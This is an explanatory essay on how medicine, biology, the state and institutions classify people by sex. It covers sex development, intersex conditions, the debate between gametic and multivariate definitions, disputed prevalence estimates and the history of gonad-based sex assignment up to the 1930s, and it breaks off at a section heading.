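# How hospitals, sports bodies, states and software classify people by sex and gender, and where the categories fail

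## How sex traits develop and what it means to classify them

Sex classification means sorting people into male and female, and occasionally into a further category, for a practical purpose. Hospitals do it when they register a birth, states when they issue a passport, sports bodies when they run a women's event, and software companies when they write a program that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They all rely on one or two features instead of examining everything that could bear on a person's sex.

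Classifying people by sex works for nearly everyone because their sex traits are all typical of the same sex. Sex traits are the bodily features linked to reproduction: chromosomes, certain genes, the gonads (ovaries or testes), hormones, internal organs, genitals and the changes of puberty. In *Gamete Size Is Essential for Understanding Sex and Sexual Selection*, the psychologist David Frederick (2025) describes asking students in his university course on human sexuality why some of these traits are sometimes male-typical and others female-typical in the same person. This can happen because the traits develop one after another, from fertilisation to the teens, and a change at one step can leave the others unaffected.

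### From fertilisation to puberty

Sex development begins with chromosomes, the packages of DNA in each cell. Most people have 46, including two sex chromosomes, and geneticists write the usual sets as 46,XX and 46,XY. The egg supplies an X and the sperm supplies either an X or a Y, so fertilisation determines the pair. Among the less common sets, Idris, Sinclair and Ayers (2024), in *Genomic technologies and the diagnosis of 46, XY differences of sex development*, list 45,X (Turner syndrome), 47,XXY (Klinefelter syndrome) and a mix of XX and XY cells in the same body. Chromosomes can also exchange material by accident while a man's sperm are forming. According to the National Library of Medicine's *46,XX testicular disorder of sex development*, this can move SRY, the gene that starts the development of testes, from its normal place on the Y chromosome to an X. A child conceived from a sperm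 carrying that X is XX but has SRY.

For the first weeks of pregnancy, the gonads of XX and XY embryos look alike and can become either ovaries or testes. In an XY embryo, the gene SRY then becomes active and switches on another gene, SOX9, which starts the testis pathway and suppresses the ovarian one. According to Idris and colleagues, SOX9 turns some of the gonad's cells into Sertoli cells. These release factors that turn other cells into Leydig cells, which make testosterone and related hormones, together called androgens.

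Some genes actively promote the development of ovaries, which biologists long thought formed by default when SRY was missing. *Beyond Gender Binarism* (de-Jesús Villa, 2025), an essay that argues for changes in medical training, mentions two of these genes. XY people with extra copies of WNT4 can have a rudimentary uterus, and XX people whose RSPO1 gene does not work can develop an ovotestis, a gonad with both ovarian and testicular tissue. According to the essay, the gonads form between the eighth and twelfth weeks.

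Testis development can also go several other ways. In 46,XY complete gonadal dysgenesis, or Swyer syndrome, working testes never form. In partial gonadal dysgenesis they form incompletely, and the genitals may look male, female or somewhere between. In testicular regression the testes form and then wither, sometimes leaving a child with typical male genitals and no testes. Grinspon and Rey (2019) note that XX fetuses can also develop testicular tissue, with or without SRY. SRY is therefore the usual trigger for testes, but its presence or absence doesn't always match whether a person has them. This matters in elite sport because governing bodies now use SRY to keep some athletes out of women's events.

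Once testes exist, their hormones shape the rest of the reproductive system. Every early fetus has two sets of ducts. The Müllerian ducts can become the fallopian tubes, uterus, cervix and upper vagina. The Wolffian ducts can become the epididymis and vas deferens, which store and carry sperm. Sertoli cells in the testes release anti-Müllerian hormone, which breaks down the Müllerian ducts, while androgens from the testes' Leydig cells make the Wolffian ducts develop. The enzyme 5-alpha reductase converts one of these androgens, testosterone, into the more potent dihydrotestosterone, which causes the tissue that would otherwise become a clitoris and labia to become a penis and scrotum. The genitals have their outward form by about the fourth month.

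Since the two hormones do separate jobs, one can fail while the other works. A boy whose body does not make or respond to anti-Müllerian hormone has typical male genitals and a uterus. An XY baby with testes but too little 5-alpha reductase may have genitals that look female or ambiguous. In XX fetuses, androgens from outside the gonads can alter genital development. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) is a shortage of an enzyme, most often 21-hydroxylase, that the adrenal glands above the kidneys need to make their own hormones. In its classic form, the glands make too much androgen before birth, and a fetus with ovaries and a uterus develops genitals that look partly or, rarely, wholly male.

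At puberty, sex hormones cause breasts, beards and deeper voices to develop. Some children with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency are raised as girls until puberty, when their bodies change in a male direction because testosterone alone is enough to deepen the voice, enlarge the phallus and grow a beard. Idris and colleagues report that some of them then change gender. The traits that develop at puberty are also the ones in which ordinary men and women overlap most. Joel (2012), in *Genetic-gonadal-genitals sex (3G-sex) and the misconception of brain and gender*, points out that many men have some breast growth and some women have facial hair in the male pattern. Yet people use these traits to judge the sex of strangers. Frederick observes that we rarely know a new acquaintance's genitals, and judge from the face, figure, haircut and clothes.

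### One body, step by step

In people with complete androgen insensitivity, some sex traits are typical of males and others of females. Testosterone acts on a cell only if the cell has a working androgen receptor, a protein that binds the hormone, attaches to DNA and controls the activity of other genes. The gene for the receptor is on the X chromosome, so an XY person has only one copy. According to *Androgen Insensitivity Syndrome*, an entry in the clinical reference GeneReviews, more than 550 single-letter changes in that gene can cause some form of insensitivity.

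In an XY fetus whose androgen receptor does not work at all, SRY still triggers the development of testes. Their Sertoli cells release anti-Müllerian hormone, so the fetus has no uterus, fallopian tubes or cervix. Their Leydig cells make normal or even raised amounts of testosterone, but no tissue can respond to it. The Wolffian ducts mostly fail to develop. The genitals take the typical female form, with a short vagina that ends blind, and the testes stay in the abdomen, groin or labia. At birth, a midwife or doctor sees a vulva and has no reason to record anything other than a girl.

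She usually learns of the condition either in childhood, when someone finds a lump in her groin that proves to be a testis, or in her teens, when her breasts develop but her periods do not start. Her breasts grow because her testes make some oestrogen and her body converts androgens into more. Her pubic and underarm hair, which depends on androgens, is sparse or absent. A chromosome test shows 46,XY. She is almost certainly infertile. GeneReviews describes the gender identity of people with the condition as typically female.

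The chromosome test measured a second trait, which did not match the first, though the girl's body had not changed. The order of the measurements depends partly on the available technology and can now be reversed. GeneReviews cites a pregnancy in which a screening test found Y-chromosome DNA while ultrasound showed female genitals, so the doctors knew of the mismatch before the birth. Such a mismatch can also have legal consequences. In 1999, in a case unrelated to androgen insensitivity, a court relied on chromosomes alone to determine a person's sex. A court that applied the same rule to this girl would find her male.

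In the partial forms of the condition, a person's gene variant is an even less reliable guide to the sex on their record. One database of receptor variants lists 45 instances in which the same variant produced different outward traits in different people. Doctors may have grounds to recommend raising one affected child in a family as a boy and another as a girl.

### Four conditions under four rules

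Suppose an institution had to classify people with other conditions by one of four rules. The chromosome rule counts people with XY chromosomes as male and people with XX as female. The SRY rule counts anyone with the gene as male and anyone without it as female. The gonad rule counts people with testes as male and people with ovaries as female, and the genital rule does the same for a penis or a vulva at birth. The table shows the sex each rule returns, or "none" where the trait fits neither category.

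| Condition | Chromosomes | SRY | Gonads | Genitals at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete androgen insensitivity | male | male | male | female |
| 46,XX congenital adrenal hyperplasia, classic form | female | female | female | often none (ambiguous); male in the extreme form |
| 46,XX testicular DSD | female | male in about 80%; female in the rest | male | male in about 85%; none in about 15% (ambiguous) |
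| 46,XY complete gonadal dysgenesis | male | male, unless the gene is missing | none (streaks of tissue); male if malformed testes count | female |

The third row describes people with XX chromosomes and two testes, most of whom have SRY because of the accident in the father's sperm. The percentages come from Délot and Vilain's *Nonsyndromic 46,XX Testicular Disorders/Differences of Sex Development* (2003), which reports that most of these people see a doctor only after puberty, as men with typical male genitals, small testes and no sperm. In the fourth row, faults in SRY account for only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, according to GeneReviews' *Nonsyndromic Disorders of Testicular Development Overview*. A faulty copy may still give a positive result on a test that looks only for the gene's presence.

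No two columns match, and the chromosome and genital rules never give the same sex, except in the rare XX newborn whose genitals are female despite the condition. The table lists these conditions because their traits conflict; for nearly everyone, all four rules give the same answer. The exact share depends on which variations are counted, and biologists dispute both that and the definition of sex. The table shows that a rule can always give an answer and still classify people badly. The chromosome rule gives an answer for every condition here, but it classifies as male a woman with complete gonadal dysgenesis, who has a vulva, a uterus and no working testes, and who can menstruate if given the right hormones. The genital rule often gives no answer in CAH, where the other three all give female.

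Joel, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, distinguishes two ways of falling outside the pattern. Someone may have an intermediate form of a single trait, such as ambiguous genitals, or may have clearly male forms of some traits and clearly female forms of others. Staff who check only genitals will notice an ambiguous newborn at once but will see nothing unusual in a newborn with complete androgen insensitivity. The encyclopedia article *Congenital adrenal hyperplasia due to 21-hydroxylase deficiency* describes XX newborns with a normally formed penis and an empty scrotum, whom staff usually mistake for boys with undescended testes. Most of the time nobody suspects the condition until about a week later, when the baby starts to lose salt, which can be fatal. All of these people are misfits only in relation to a particular rule, which either cannot classify them or classifies them in a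 way that conflicts with other evidence about them. The same person may be an ordinary case under another rule.

Joel also argues that because genes, gonads and genitals agree so closely, people wrongly expect brains and personalities to divide as cleanly. She says men and women overlap heavily on most brain and personality traits that differ on average, and a person with one male-typical feature may not have others. Her evidence on personality comes from decades of psychological research in humans. Her case that brain features vary independently of one another rested mainly on animal experiments, such as one in which fifteen minutes of stress altered some sex differences in rats' brain cells and created others.

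### Recorded sex, gender and gender identity

The four rules concern bodies, but many disputes about classification concern documents, social roles or a person's sense of self. In everyday speech, people use "sex" and "gender" loosely for all of these.

Recorded sex is the male or female entry that someone makes for a person, usually at birth after looking at the genitals. Gender is the social side of being a man, a woman or something else, including roles and expectations, such as the custom of giving baby girls pink blankets. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. If a clerk typed M in the birth register by mistake and the child grew up knowing herself to be a girl, her recorded sex would be wrong, but her gender identity would be unaffected. Joel notes that researchers have broadened the meanings of both "sex" and "gender" since psychologists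 first distinguished them, and that some now write "sex/gender" because they regard the two as inseparable in practice.

Being intersex is also different from being transgender. An intersex person has inborn sex traits that do not all fit the typical male or typical female pattern. The woman with complete androgen insensitivity is intersex, but she is not transgender, because she was registered as female and thinks of herself as a woman. A transgender person has a gender identity that differs from their recorded sex. If a doctor recorded someone with XY chromosomes, testes and a penis as male, and she knows herself to be a woman, she is transgender but not intersex. A person can be both. GeneReviews cites two reports of people with complete androgen insensitivity whose gender identity was male.

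Doctors mostly refer to intersex traits as DSD. An international meeting of specialists proposed the term in October 2005, as short for "disorders of sex development", to replace older labels such as "true hermaphrodite". Délot and Vilain explain that many now read the first D as "differences", to lessen stigma. Many people with these traits prefer "intersex".

### Classification as work

Biologists can describe sex traits, but biology does not settle which ones a passport office or a sports federation should use. Someone has to choose, and someone has to apply that choice to each person. The classic study of this kind of work is *Sorting Things Out* (1999), in which Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine systems for classifying causes of death, tuberculosis patients, nursing tasks and, in South Africa, race. They define a classification system as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical,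 into which people put things to get some further work done.

An ideal system, in their account, would apply one consistent principle, keep its categories from overlapping, and have a place for everything it covers. They had found no working system that met all three conditions and doubted that any could. A two-category system for sex also fails to meet them. Classifying most newborns by genitals and the doubtful cases by chromosomes mixes two principles. The table of rules shows people who belong in both categories, depending on the principle, and people who belong in neither under some principles.

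One of their examples, the international list of causes of death, involves every choice that a classifier of people has to make. Governments base their health statistics on this list, which must put stillbirths and the deaths of living infants in separate categories. Nobody can observe "life" in a body directly, so a committee of statisticians used attempted breaths and body weight as proxies, which are traits that people measure because they cannot, or do not, measure the thing they care about. The committee then had to choose a cut-off for the number of breaths. For cases that fit no other category, the list has entries marked "not elsewhere classified". Its designers scattered these entries through the lower levels so that doubtful deaths would not pile up under a single heading.

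Such choices often have mundane causes. Bowker and Star report that the first version of the list had about 200 diseases because that was how many lines fit on the census sheets at the time. Once a system is running, people forget the arguments behind it, which survive, if at all, in an archive or as a fixed menu in software. Users may then change their practice to fit the categories, which Bowker and Star call convergence. If doctors record only the physical signs of an illness and offer only physical treatments, the illness will come to look purely physical.

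Star (2010) points out in *Residual Categories* that a box marked "none of the above" lumps together people who have little in common, such as those with an undiscovered condition, those with a shameful one and those who did not understand the question. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations puts jobs in its leftover codes when too few people hold them to matter statistically. Star remarks that this rule makes the prime minister a leftover, which shows that rarity is a poor guide to importance. Rarity also affects how it feels to be left over. An adolescent with a rare cancer in 1979, at the unrecognised start of the AIDS epidemic, suffered alone as far as he or she knew, while many people in the same position can become a social movement. Star regarded the way a society treats those left over as the mark of its moral order.

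Bowker and Star use the word "torque", meaning a twisting, for what happens when a person's life conflicts with their label for years. Their starkest example is apartheid South Africa, where the state assigned everyone to one of four racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and go to school. More than 100,000 people formally appealed against their classification, and the authorities refused most of the appeals. Bowker and Star draw on such cases to ask, of any label, whether the person chose it, who else controls it, and whether anyone can remove it.

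The comparison with sex is limited because apartheid's racial groups drew on what Bowker and Star call confused eugenics, whereas the traits behind male and female occur together in nearly everyone and have an obvious connection with reproduction. Bowker and Star do not consider classifying wrong in itself. They call it inescapable, and dangerous because each category favours one point of view and silences another. They did not study sex classification at length, though they suggest testing the force of categories by ignoring one's gender and using the nearest toilet. Their way of examining an institution still applies to sex, and it comes down to five questions.

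1. Which trait does the institution measure, and for what is that trait a proxy? SRY can stand in for testes, and a face can stand in for almost anything.
2. Who decides? The person who wrote the rule is seldom the one who applies it, and neither may be the one who has to live with the result.
3. What is the cut-off? Some traits, such as a hormone level or the size of a newborn's phallus, come in degrees, and someone has to pick the number that divides male from female.
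4. What happens to misfits? An institution may send them for more tests, force them into a box, alter their bodies, turn them away, or never notice them.
5. Can they appeal, and to whom? If they can, it matters what counts as evidence, since a person who appeals by pointing to one trait may face an official who recognises only another.

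## How sex is defined in biology, and how many people fall outside two categories

In recent years biologists have argued in their journals over which traits make an animal male or female, and in 2025 the argument entered American politics. The gametic definition classifies an organism by the size of the reproductive cells, or gametes, that it makes. The multivariate definition treats sex as a combination of traits that usually, but not always, go together. The best-known estimates of how many people are neither male nor female, 1.7 per cent and 0.018 per cent, differ because they include different medical conditions, not because of this dispute.

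### The gametic definition

In nearly all animals and many-celled plants, a small gamete fuses with a large one, which biologists call anisogamy. *Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy* (Janicke, Arnqvist and colleagues, 2026) defines the male strategy as producing many small gametes and the female strategy as producing fewer, better-stocked ones. Geoff Parker, a co-author, helped to work out in the 1970s why two sizes evolve. An organism has limited material to put into its gametes, so it can make many or stock each one well. Selection pushes towards these two extremes, and theory predicts exactly two sizes. Anisogamy has evolved separately many times, always with two classes of gamete, though in a few algae the classes overlap slightly in size.

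Some fungi and algae make gametes of a single size, so on this definition they have no sexes, only mating types. A gamete can fuse only with one from a different mating type. One fungus has at least 28,000 mating types, according to *Evolution, Development, and the Incoherence of Sex* (Warkentin, Falk and Casper, 2026). Headlines about fungi with thousands of sexes come from confusing mating types with sexes.

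The best argument for the gametic definition is that it works across species when every other trait fails. Male mammals usually have two different sex chromosomes, but in birds the females do. In many reptiles, the temperature of the egg determines sex. Male seahorses carry the pregnancy, but biologists can still call them male because they make the sperm. The definition also helps explain other differences. An animal that makes many sperm usually gains more from an extra mating than one that makes few eggs, so males tend to compete harder for mates and females tend to do more of the parenting. Janicke and colleagues say that data from many kinds of animal support this pattern, but they acknowledge exceptions such as phalaropes, shorebirds whose ornamented females compete for choosy males.

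In *Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes* (2025), Colin Wright, a biologist at the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, distinguishes the mechanism that directs a body's development from what makes that body male or female. In his view, a man with XXY chromosomes has an unusual version of the mechanism but doesn't belong to a third sex, because there is no third gamete for him to make. Wright defines an individual's sex by which gamete its reproductive system has the function of producing, which lets him classify children, women past menopause and infertile men. Janicke and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by looking at an individual's path of development.

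Neither wording covers everybody. The woman with complete gonadal dysgenesis, who is male under the chromosome rule, has streaks of tissue instead of gonads. She makes no gametes, and it's hard to say which kind her body has the function of making. Wright accepts that some people are hard to classify clearly, but replies that an ambiguous body is not a third sex.

### The multivariate definition

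McLaughlin, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate Models of Animal Sex*, describe sex as a constructed category that operates at the levels of genes, hormones, anatomy and behaviour. They point out that biologists rarely measure gametes directly, and that the traits they measure instead don't always match gamete type. Evolution also acts on those other traits. In the northern jacana, a wading bird, the egg-layers compete more strongly for mates than the sperm-producers do, so someone who knew only a bird's gametes would probably guess its behaviour wrong.

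McLaughlin and colleagues present the white-throated sparrow as a species with more than two sexes. The birds come in two colour forms, associated with a large inverted stretch of one chromosome, and a bird's colour and sex together determine which birds it usually breeds with. A biologist using the gametic definition would say that the species has two sexes, each in two colours. Both would agree on the facts about the birds and disagree only about what counts as a sex.

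Wright's main objection to the multivariate definition is that it is circular. To call a hormone level or plumage "male-typical", a biologist must already know which animals are male, and that knowledge ultimately comes from gametes. Janicke and colleagues add that it is unclear how to weigh the traits against one another. For example, a woman with complete androgen insensitivity has testes, a vulva and breasts, and the multivariate model has no agreed formula for combining them. I find no good answer to the circularity charge if the model is supposed to define "male" and "female".

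It is more useful for describing bodies, and Wright himself grants that it helps doctors make a diagnosis.

Dana Mahr (2026), a scholar of science and technology studies, raises a different objection to the gametic definition in *Response to Wright's (2025) "Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes"*, arguing that the choice of gametes as the defining trait was itself shaped by history and culture. Wright (2026), in *Response to Mahr's (2026) Response to Wright's (2025)*, compares sex to water, whose name people chose but whose molecule would have the same structure under any other name. Both have a point. Gametes come in two sizes whatever people call them, but people decided to reserve the word "sex" for that fact. Janicke and colleagues concede that the debate is partly about terms.

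### Definitions and proxies

Janicke's paper appeared in *Ecology Letters* in July 2026. Four months earlier, Eppley, Lee and colleagues (2026) had taken a very different view in the same journal. Their paper, *There is No Consensus on Biological Sex*, argues that every definition of sex involves assumptions. Biologists often have to kill an animal to see its gametes, so most rely on a proxy such as a gene, a gonad or feather colour, and assume that it predicts the gametes. When researchers compared such proxies in salmon and related fish, the results conflicted in 3 to 25 per cent of cases. Some female hummingbirds have the bright throats of males, so a biologist judging by plumage in the field would record them as male, while one who examined their gametes would record them as female.

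According to Eppley and colleagues, supporters of the multivariate definition have the same problem, because in practice they too sort animals by a single trait, and different laboratories choose different traits. Eppley's group recommends that researchers state which trait they used and how often it is misleading, and that they claim to use the gametic definition only when they have examined gametes.

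The gametic definition can be sound even if people have to detect sex indirectly, as they do with most diseases. The indirectness matters more for institutions, which have only the proxy, since nobody checks newborns, passport applicants or sprinters for sperm or eggs.

### The letters of 2025

Eppley and colleagues wrote after a public dispute among biologists, prompted by US Executive Order 14168, which treats sex as binary and unchangeable. In 2025 the presidents of the Society for the Study of Evolution, the American Society of Naturalists and the Society of Systematic Biologists responded to the order with an open letter to the President and Congress, favouring a multivariate definition. Dissenting members gathered signatures for a counter-letter, which the biologists Coyne and Maroja published. It objected that the presidents had described sex as a spectrum "in humans and all other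 species" and argued for the gametic definition. The societies' letter was then withdrawn because of the debate among their members.

Eppley and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that biologists have no consensus. It is good evidence that three presidents couldn't speak for their members on this subject, but it does little to settle which definition is better, since neither a letter nor a list of signatures adds facts about animals.

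### Two gamete types and two boxes on a form

The two sides agree on more than their letters suggest. McLaughlin and colleagues give gamete size as an example of a trait that divides strictly in two. Janicke and colleagues write that a binary definition does not mean that individuals "necessarily fall into two classes", because an individual can produce one kind of gamete, the other, both or neither. They also say that the definition sets no limits on human gender identities. They consider it a fallacy to deny the variety of those identities because sex is binary, or to deny that sex is binary because the identities vary.

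The existence of two gamete types does not imply that every person fits one of two boxes on a form. Similarly, a country can have exactly two official languages while some of its residents speak both and others speak neither. Concluding that everyone fits the form requires two more premises: that each person belongs to exactly one of the two reproductive classes, and that the trait the clerk relies on shows which one.

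Both premises hold for nearly everyone, but they fail in different people. The first fails for the woman with complete gonadal dysgenesis, who has no working gonads. The second fails for an XX baby with CAH who has ovaries and a normally formed penis, and whom staff usually register as a boy. Warkentin and colleagues separate the ideas in a similar way, with one number for the size of gametes, another for which gametes an organism makes, and a third for the traits that tend to go with making them. They complain that people switch between the three without noticing. Janicke and colleagues similarly warn that problems arise in society if people assume that sex is always tied to chromosomes, hormones or anatomy.

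### How 1.7 per cent became 0.018 per cent

The most widely quoted count comes from *How sexually dimorphic are we?* by Blackless, Fausto-Sterling and colleagues (2000). They searched the medical literature from 1955 onwards for the frequency of any departure from an ideal male or female body in chromosomes, gonads, hormones or genitals. Ten categories added up to about 1.7 per cent of births, a figure the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling then publicised in her book *Sexing the Body*. She offered it as an order of magnitude, not a precise count.

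In *How Common Is Intersex?*, the psychologist Leonard Sax (2002) proposed calling a condition intersex only if a person's chromosomes conflict with their bodily appearance, or if that appearance is not classifiable as male or female. He then removed the five most common categories from the list. The table shows how each removal changes the total.

| Heading in the 2000 count | Cases per 100,000 births | Total left after striking it out |
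|---|---|---|
| Late-onset CAH | 1,500 | 228 |
| Klinefelter syndrome (XXY) | 92 | 136 |
| Other sex-chromosome sets, such as XXX and XYY | 64 | 72 |
| Turner syndrome (a single X) | 37 | 35 |
| Vaginal agenesis (part of the vagina does not form) | 17 | 18 |

The remaining 18 cases per 100,000 make up the 0.018 per cent. They consist of classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia (7.8), complete androgen insensitivity (7.6), people with both ovarian and testicular tissue (1.2), unexplained cases (0.9) and partial androgen insensitivity (0.8).

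Late-onset CAH matters most because it makes up about seven-eighths of the original total. It is a milder form of the enzyme shortage behind classic CAH, and babies who have it are born with genitals typical for their chromosomes. Women with the condition first see a doctor at an average age of about 24, usually for irregular periods, body hair, acne or infertility, and many men never find out they have it. In one study of 220 affected women, a tenth had a mildly enlarged clitoris, and the researchers reported no more marked genital differences. Blackless and colleagues argued that the condition might lead to genital surgery, but Sax found that their only source was a magazine article about a woman with androgen insensitivity.

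Sax was right that the figure had misled people. A reviewer in *American Scientist* wrote that 17 people in 1,000 had XY chromosomes with female anatomy, XX chromosomes with male anatomy, or a mixture, but by Fausto-Sterling's own numbers fewer than 1 in 5,000 did. Her case histories also all came from that small group.

The frequency of CAH also varies so much between populations that any single figure is doubtful. InterAction, an Australian intersex organisation, quotes rates from 0.005 per thousand in New Zealand to 37 per thousand among Ashkenazi Jews. The higher figure must include the late-onset form, so a worldwide total depends heavily on which rates are averaged. InterAction rejects narrow definitions such as Sax's because it exists to help anyone whose inborn sex characteristics put them at risk of stigma or harm, whether or not their genitals look unusual.

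Sax's five headings leave out two groups that meet his definition: men with XX chromosomes, and women with XY chromosomes and complete gonadal dysgenesis. Both conditions are rare, so adding them would probably not change the total much. His conclusion that more than 99.98 per cent of humans are either male or female also depends on how he chose to classify people. He counted men with XXY chromosomes as male, and anyone who does not will get a different percentage from the same births.

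Both figures were still in use in 2026, when Mahr cited about 2 per cent against Wright. Wright answered with 0.018 per cent and added that neither number affects how many sexes there are. He is correct under the gametic definition, but hospitals and registry offices need the numbers to know how many people their forms will not fit.

### Whether Klinefelter and Turner syndromes count

Once late-onset CAH is excluded, the largest remaining dispute is over people with an unusual set of sex chromosomes. *Shifting syndromes* (Griffiths, 2018) traces how two of these conditions came to be classed as intersex. Henry Turner described Turner syndrome in 1938 in seven young women with short stature, webbed necks and little sexual development. Harry Klinefelter and two colleagues described Klinefelter syndrome in 1942 in nine men with small testes and enlarged breasts. Neither description cast doubt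 on the patients' sex, and Klinefelter always insisted that his patients were men.

Medicine came to link Turner and Klinefelter syndromes with intersex because doctors misread a new test. In the late 1940s two Canadian researchers studying fatigue in cats noticed a small dark body in the nerve cells of females that was missing in males. Doctors could look for it in cells swabbed from inside the cheek, and they took its presence to mean XX chromosomes and its absence to mean XY. Many women with Turner syndrome lacked it and some men with Klinefelter syndrome had it, so doctors reclassified them as "sex-reversed". In 1959 better techniques showed that the men were XXY and the women had a single X, but by then the link with intersex was firmly established, and it remained.

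The specialists who replaced the older terms with DSD kept both syndromes, classing them as sex-chromosome DSD. Some doctors would still prefer to exclude them by restricting the term to conditions that raise a question about a baby's sex at birth. Griffiths does not think better genetics will settle the disagreement. He asks who gets to draw the boundary, and quotes an activist's proposal to define intersex by what people live through when their bodies do not fit social ideas of male and female. It would be very hard to count people under that definition, though it may better describe why the people concerned want a name.

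### What clinics and DNA tests find

The 2000 count combined studies done for other purposes. Metzger, Aebi-Ochsner and colleagues counted patients directly in *Prevalence of Differences of Sex Development Among Pediatric Endocrine Care Centers* (2025). Ten of Switzerland's eleven children's hospital departments for hormone disorders and eight private practices searched their records for children born between 2000 and 2019 with any DSD. They found 561 among about 1.5 million births, or 1 in 2,735. Nearly half had a sex-chromosome condition. Without those cases, the rate is about 19 per 100,000, close to Sax's 18.

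The match is partly luck, because more than a third of those remaining Swiss children were XY and had severe genital anomalies that Sax's list doesn't include, mostly a urethra that opens near the scrotum instead of at the tip of the penis.

Swiss law allows only male or female on the birth register. Doctors did not assign a sex immediately after birth to 18 of the 561 children, or about 1 in 85,000 births. Another 40 were registered as the opposite of the sex their chromosomes would suggest, 28 XY children as girls and 12 XX children as boys. The true number is probably higher, since many girls with androgen insensitivity learn of it only in their teens.

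Late diagnosis distorts the chromosome figures much more. The Swiss clinics knew of one boy with Klinefelter syndrome (XXY) in every 10,660. Davis, Teerlink and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence, Morbidity, and Mortality of Men With Sex Chromosome Aneuploidy*, used DNA instead of diagnoses. They tested samples from 595,612 men in a research programme for US military veterans and estimated each man's number of X and Y chromosomes from the strength of the signal. One in 690 was XXY, about fifteen times the Swiss rate, and one in 800 was XYY, for a combined rate of 1 in 370.

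Only 14.2 per cent of these XXY men had a diagnosis by the age of 60, as did only two of the 747 XYY men. Veterans who volunteer for research are not a random sample, and the rates differed by ancestry, but clinic records are unlikely to be more accurate, since they would miss about six in seven of the XXY men. The XXY rate is roughly 70 per 100,000 people of both sexes, not far below the 92 that Blackless and colleagues used. Their chromosome figures therefore hold up fairly well, whether or not they should be included in the count.

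Whether the 1 in 370 men are intersex depends on the definition. Blackless and colleagues would have counted all 1,609 of them, and Sax none. Under the current medical scheme, the 862 XXY men have a DSD and the XYY men do not, although Griffiths notes that XYY seems to fit the scheme's wording, which covers any atypical development of chromosomal sex. A rule that recognised only XX and XY could not classify any of them. Their military service differed little from that of other men of the same age and ancestry, but their health was worse. Based on an index of their illnesses, the XXY men had an average estimated chance of 44 per cent of living another ten years, compared with 56 per cent for the matched men. For the XYY men the estimate was 39 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for their matches. Both groups also used more medical care and reported poorer physical health. Of the XXY men who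 answered a survey, 18 per cent had fathered a child, compared with 79 per cent of the matched men. Among the XYY men the figure was 57 per cent.

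## Assigning newborns to a sex, from the 1870s to the 1990s

Doctors had to classify people with ambiguous bodies as male or female long before they could test hormones or chromosomes. In the late nineteenth century they settled on the gonads as the deciding trait. From the 1950s they increasingly followed a team at Johns Hopkins Hospital, who held that a child could grow up as either sex if doctors chose early and altered the body to match. For most of this period, doctors called intersex people "hermaphrodites".

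### The gonad rule

In 1876 the German researcher Edwin Klebs sorted hermaphrodites into three groups by their gonads. People with both ovarian and testicular tissue were "true hermaphrodites", people with only testes were "male pseudohermaphrodites", and people with only ovaries were "female pseudohermaphrodites". In this scheme, a pseudohermaphrodite's real sex was that of the gonads, however the rest of the body looked. Earlier schemes in France and Britain had not used these divisions. In *Hermaphrodites and the Medical Invention of Sex* (1998), the historian Alice Dreger calls 1890 to 1915 the "Age of Gonads", because doctors then relied on gonadal tissue to determine sex even when it did not work.

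Dreger describes a woman she calls Sophie V., who went to a Belgian surgical clinic in 1886, aged 42 and newly married, because her husband could not enter her vagina. The doctor found what he believed to be a testicle and a penis, and declared her a man. He gave the testicle more weight than her 42 years as a woman. By the same rule, women with complete androgen insensitivity, who have testes, would also have been classed as men.

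Doctors used the gonads to determine a person's sex but could rarely examine them in a living patient, so they looked for outward signs. If someone raised as a girl played roughly or lacked the expected modesty, doctors might conclude that she had testes. They might suspect ovaries in a man with little facial or body hair. They also took attraction to women as a sign of testes.

When the proxies for sex conflicted, doctors could blame the patient instead of the rule. Louise-Julie-Anna had grown up as a woman and was attracted to men, but her doctors found a small penis and testicles. Because they regarded her as a man, they questioned her psychological and moral state. In 1911 the French physician Samuel Pozzi proposed a classification under which a person with testicles ought to desire women and a person with ovaries ought to desire men.

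The rule became stricter in 1896, when George Blacker, a London physician, and Thomas Lawrence, a museum curator, insisted that only a microscope could establish what kind of tissue a gonad contained. They reviewed the published cases of true hermaphroditism and rejected many for lack of such proof. Because doctors seldom took tissue samples from living people, they could usually confirm a new case only after death or castration. As a result, they classed nearly every ambiguous patient as male or female rather than as a true hermaphrodite.

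Dreger suggests that the scheme appealed to doctors because it preserved a firm line between the sexes while feminists and homosexuals were challenging sexual boundaries. This is plausible, but doctors' motives are harder to document than their verdicts. Some reviewers rejected her further argument that the classification helped to create a homosexual identity. Not every doctor reached a verdict. Anne Linton's *Unmaking Sex* describes a doctor who reluctantly concluded that his patient's case was one "in which it is impossible to define the sex".

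### Women with testes

Classification by gonads was of little use to a patient who had lived as a woman for decades and meant to continue. In 1915 the British surgeon Blair Bell argued that assigning people a sex to match nonfunctioning gonads would destroy their social happiness. He proposed giving weight to secondary sex characteristics, such as breasts and beards, and letting surgeons remove whatever remained confusing. Dreger credits him as the first to separate sex from gender, although medicine did not yet use the word "gender" in that sense.

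By the 1930s some British doctors were putting this approach into practice. *Diagnosing sex* (Griffiths, 2018) studies the records of Lennox Broster, a surgeon at Charing Cross Hospital in London. One patient was a 16-year-old girl who had not begun to menstruate. Broster found a moderate-sized penis and two undescended testes, and removed the testes because "she and her family wished her to remain feminine". Another patient also chose to remain a woman after he discovered her testes, and his account of her ends, "Since then she has adopted a son!"

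Mark Weston had similar anatomy but made the opposite choice. He had competed for Britain as a woman in the javelin, shot put and discus. In 1935 he came to the hospital for an opinion on his sex, having noticed that his body was unusual and that he was attracted to women. After surgery he re-registered as male, and Broster declared that "in every way he was a complete male".

Under Klebs's scheme all three were male. Broster let two of them live as women, so he was no longer following the gonads alone. Griffiths thinks Broster still believed in a true sex, and reads the exclamation mark as astonishment that such a person could become a mother. Griffiths concludes that Broster based a patient's true sex on some combination of gonads, hormones, psychology and social role. Broster did not state how to combine them, and biologists who favour a multivariate definition of sex still have this difficulty.

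### What the Hopkins team compared

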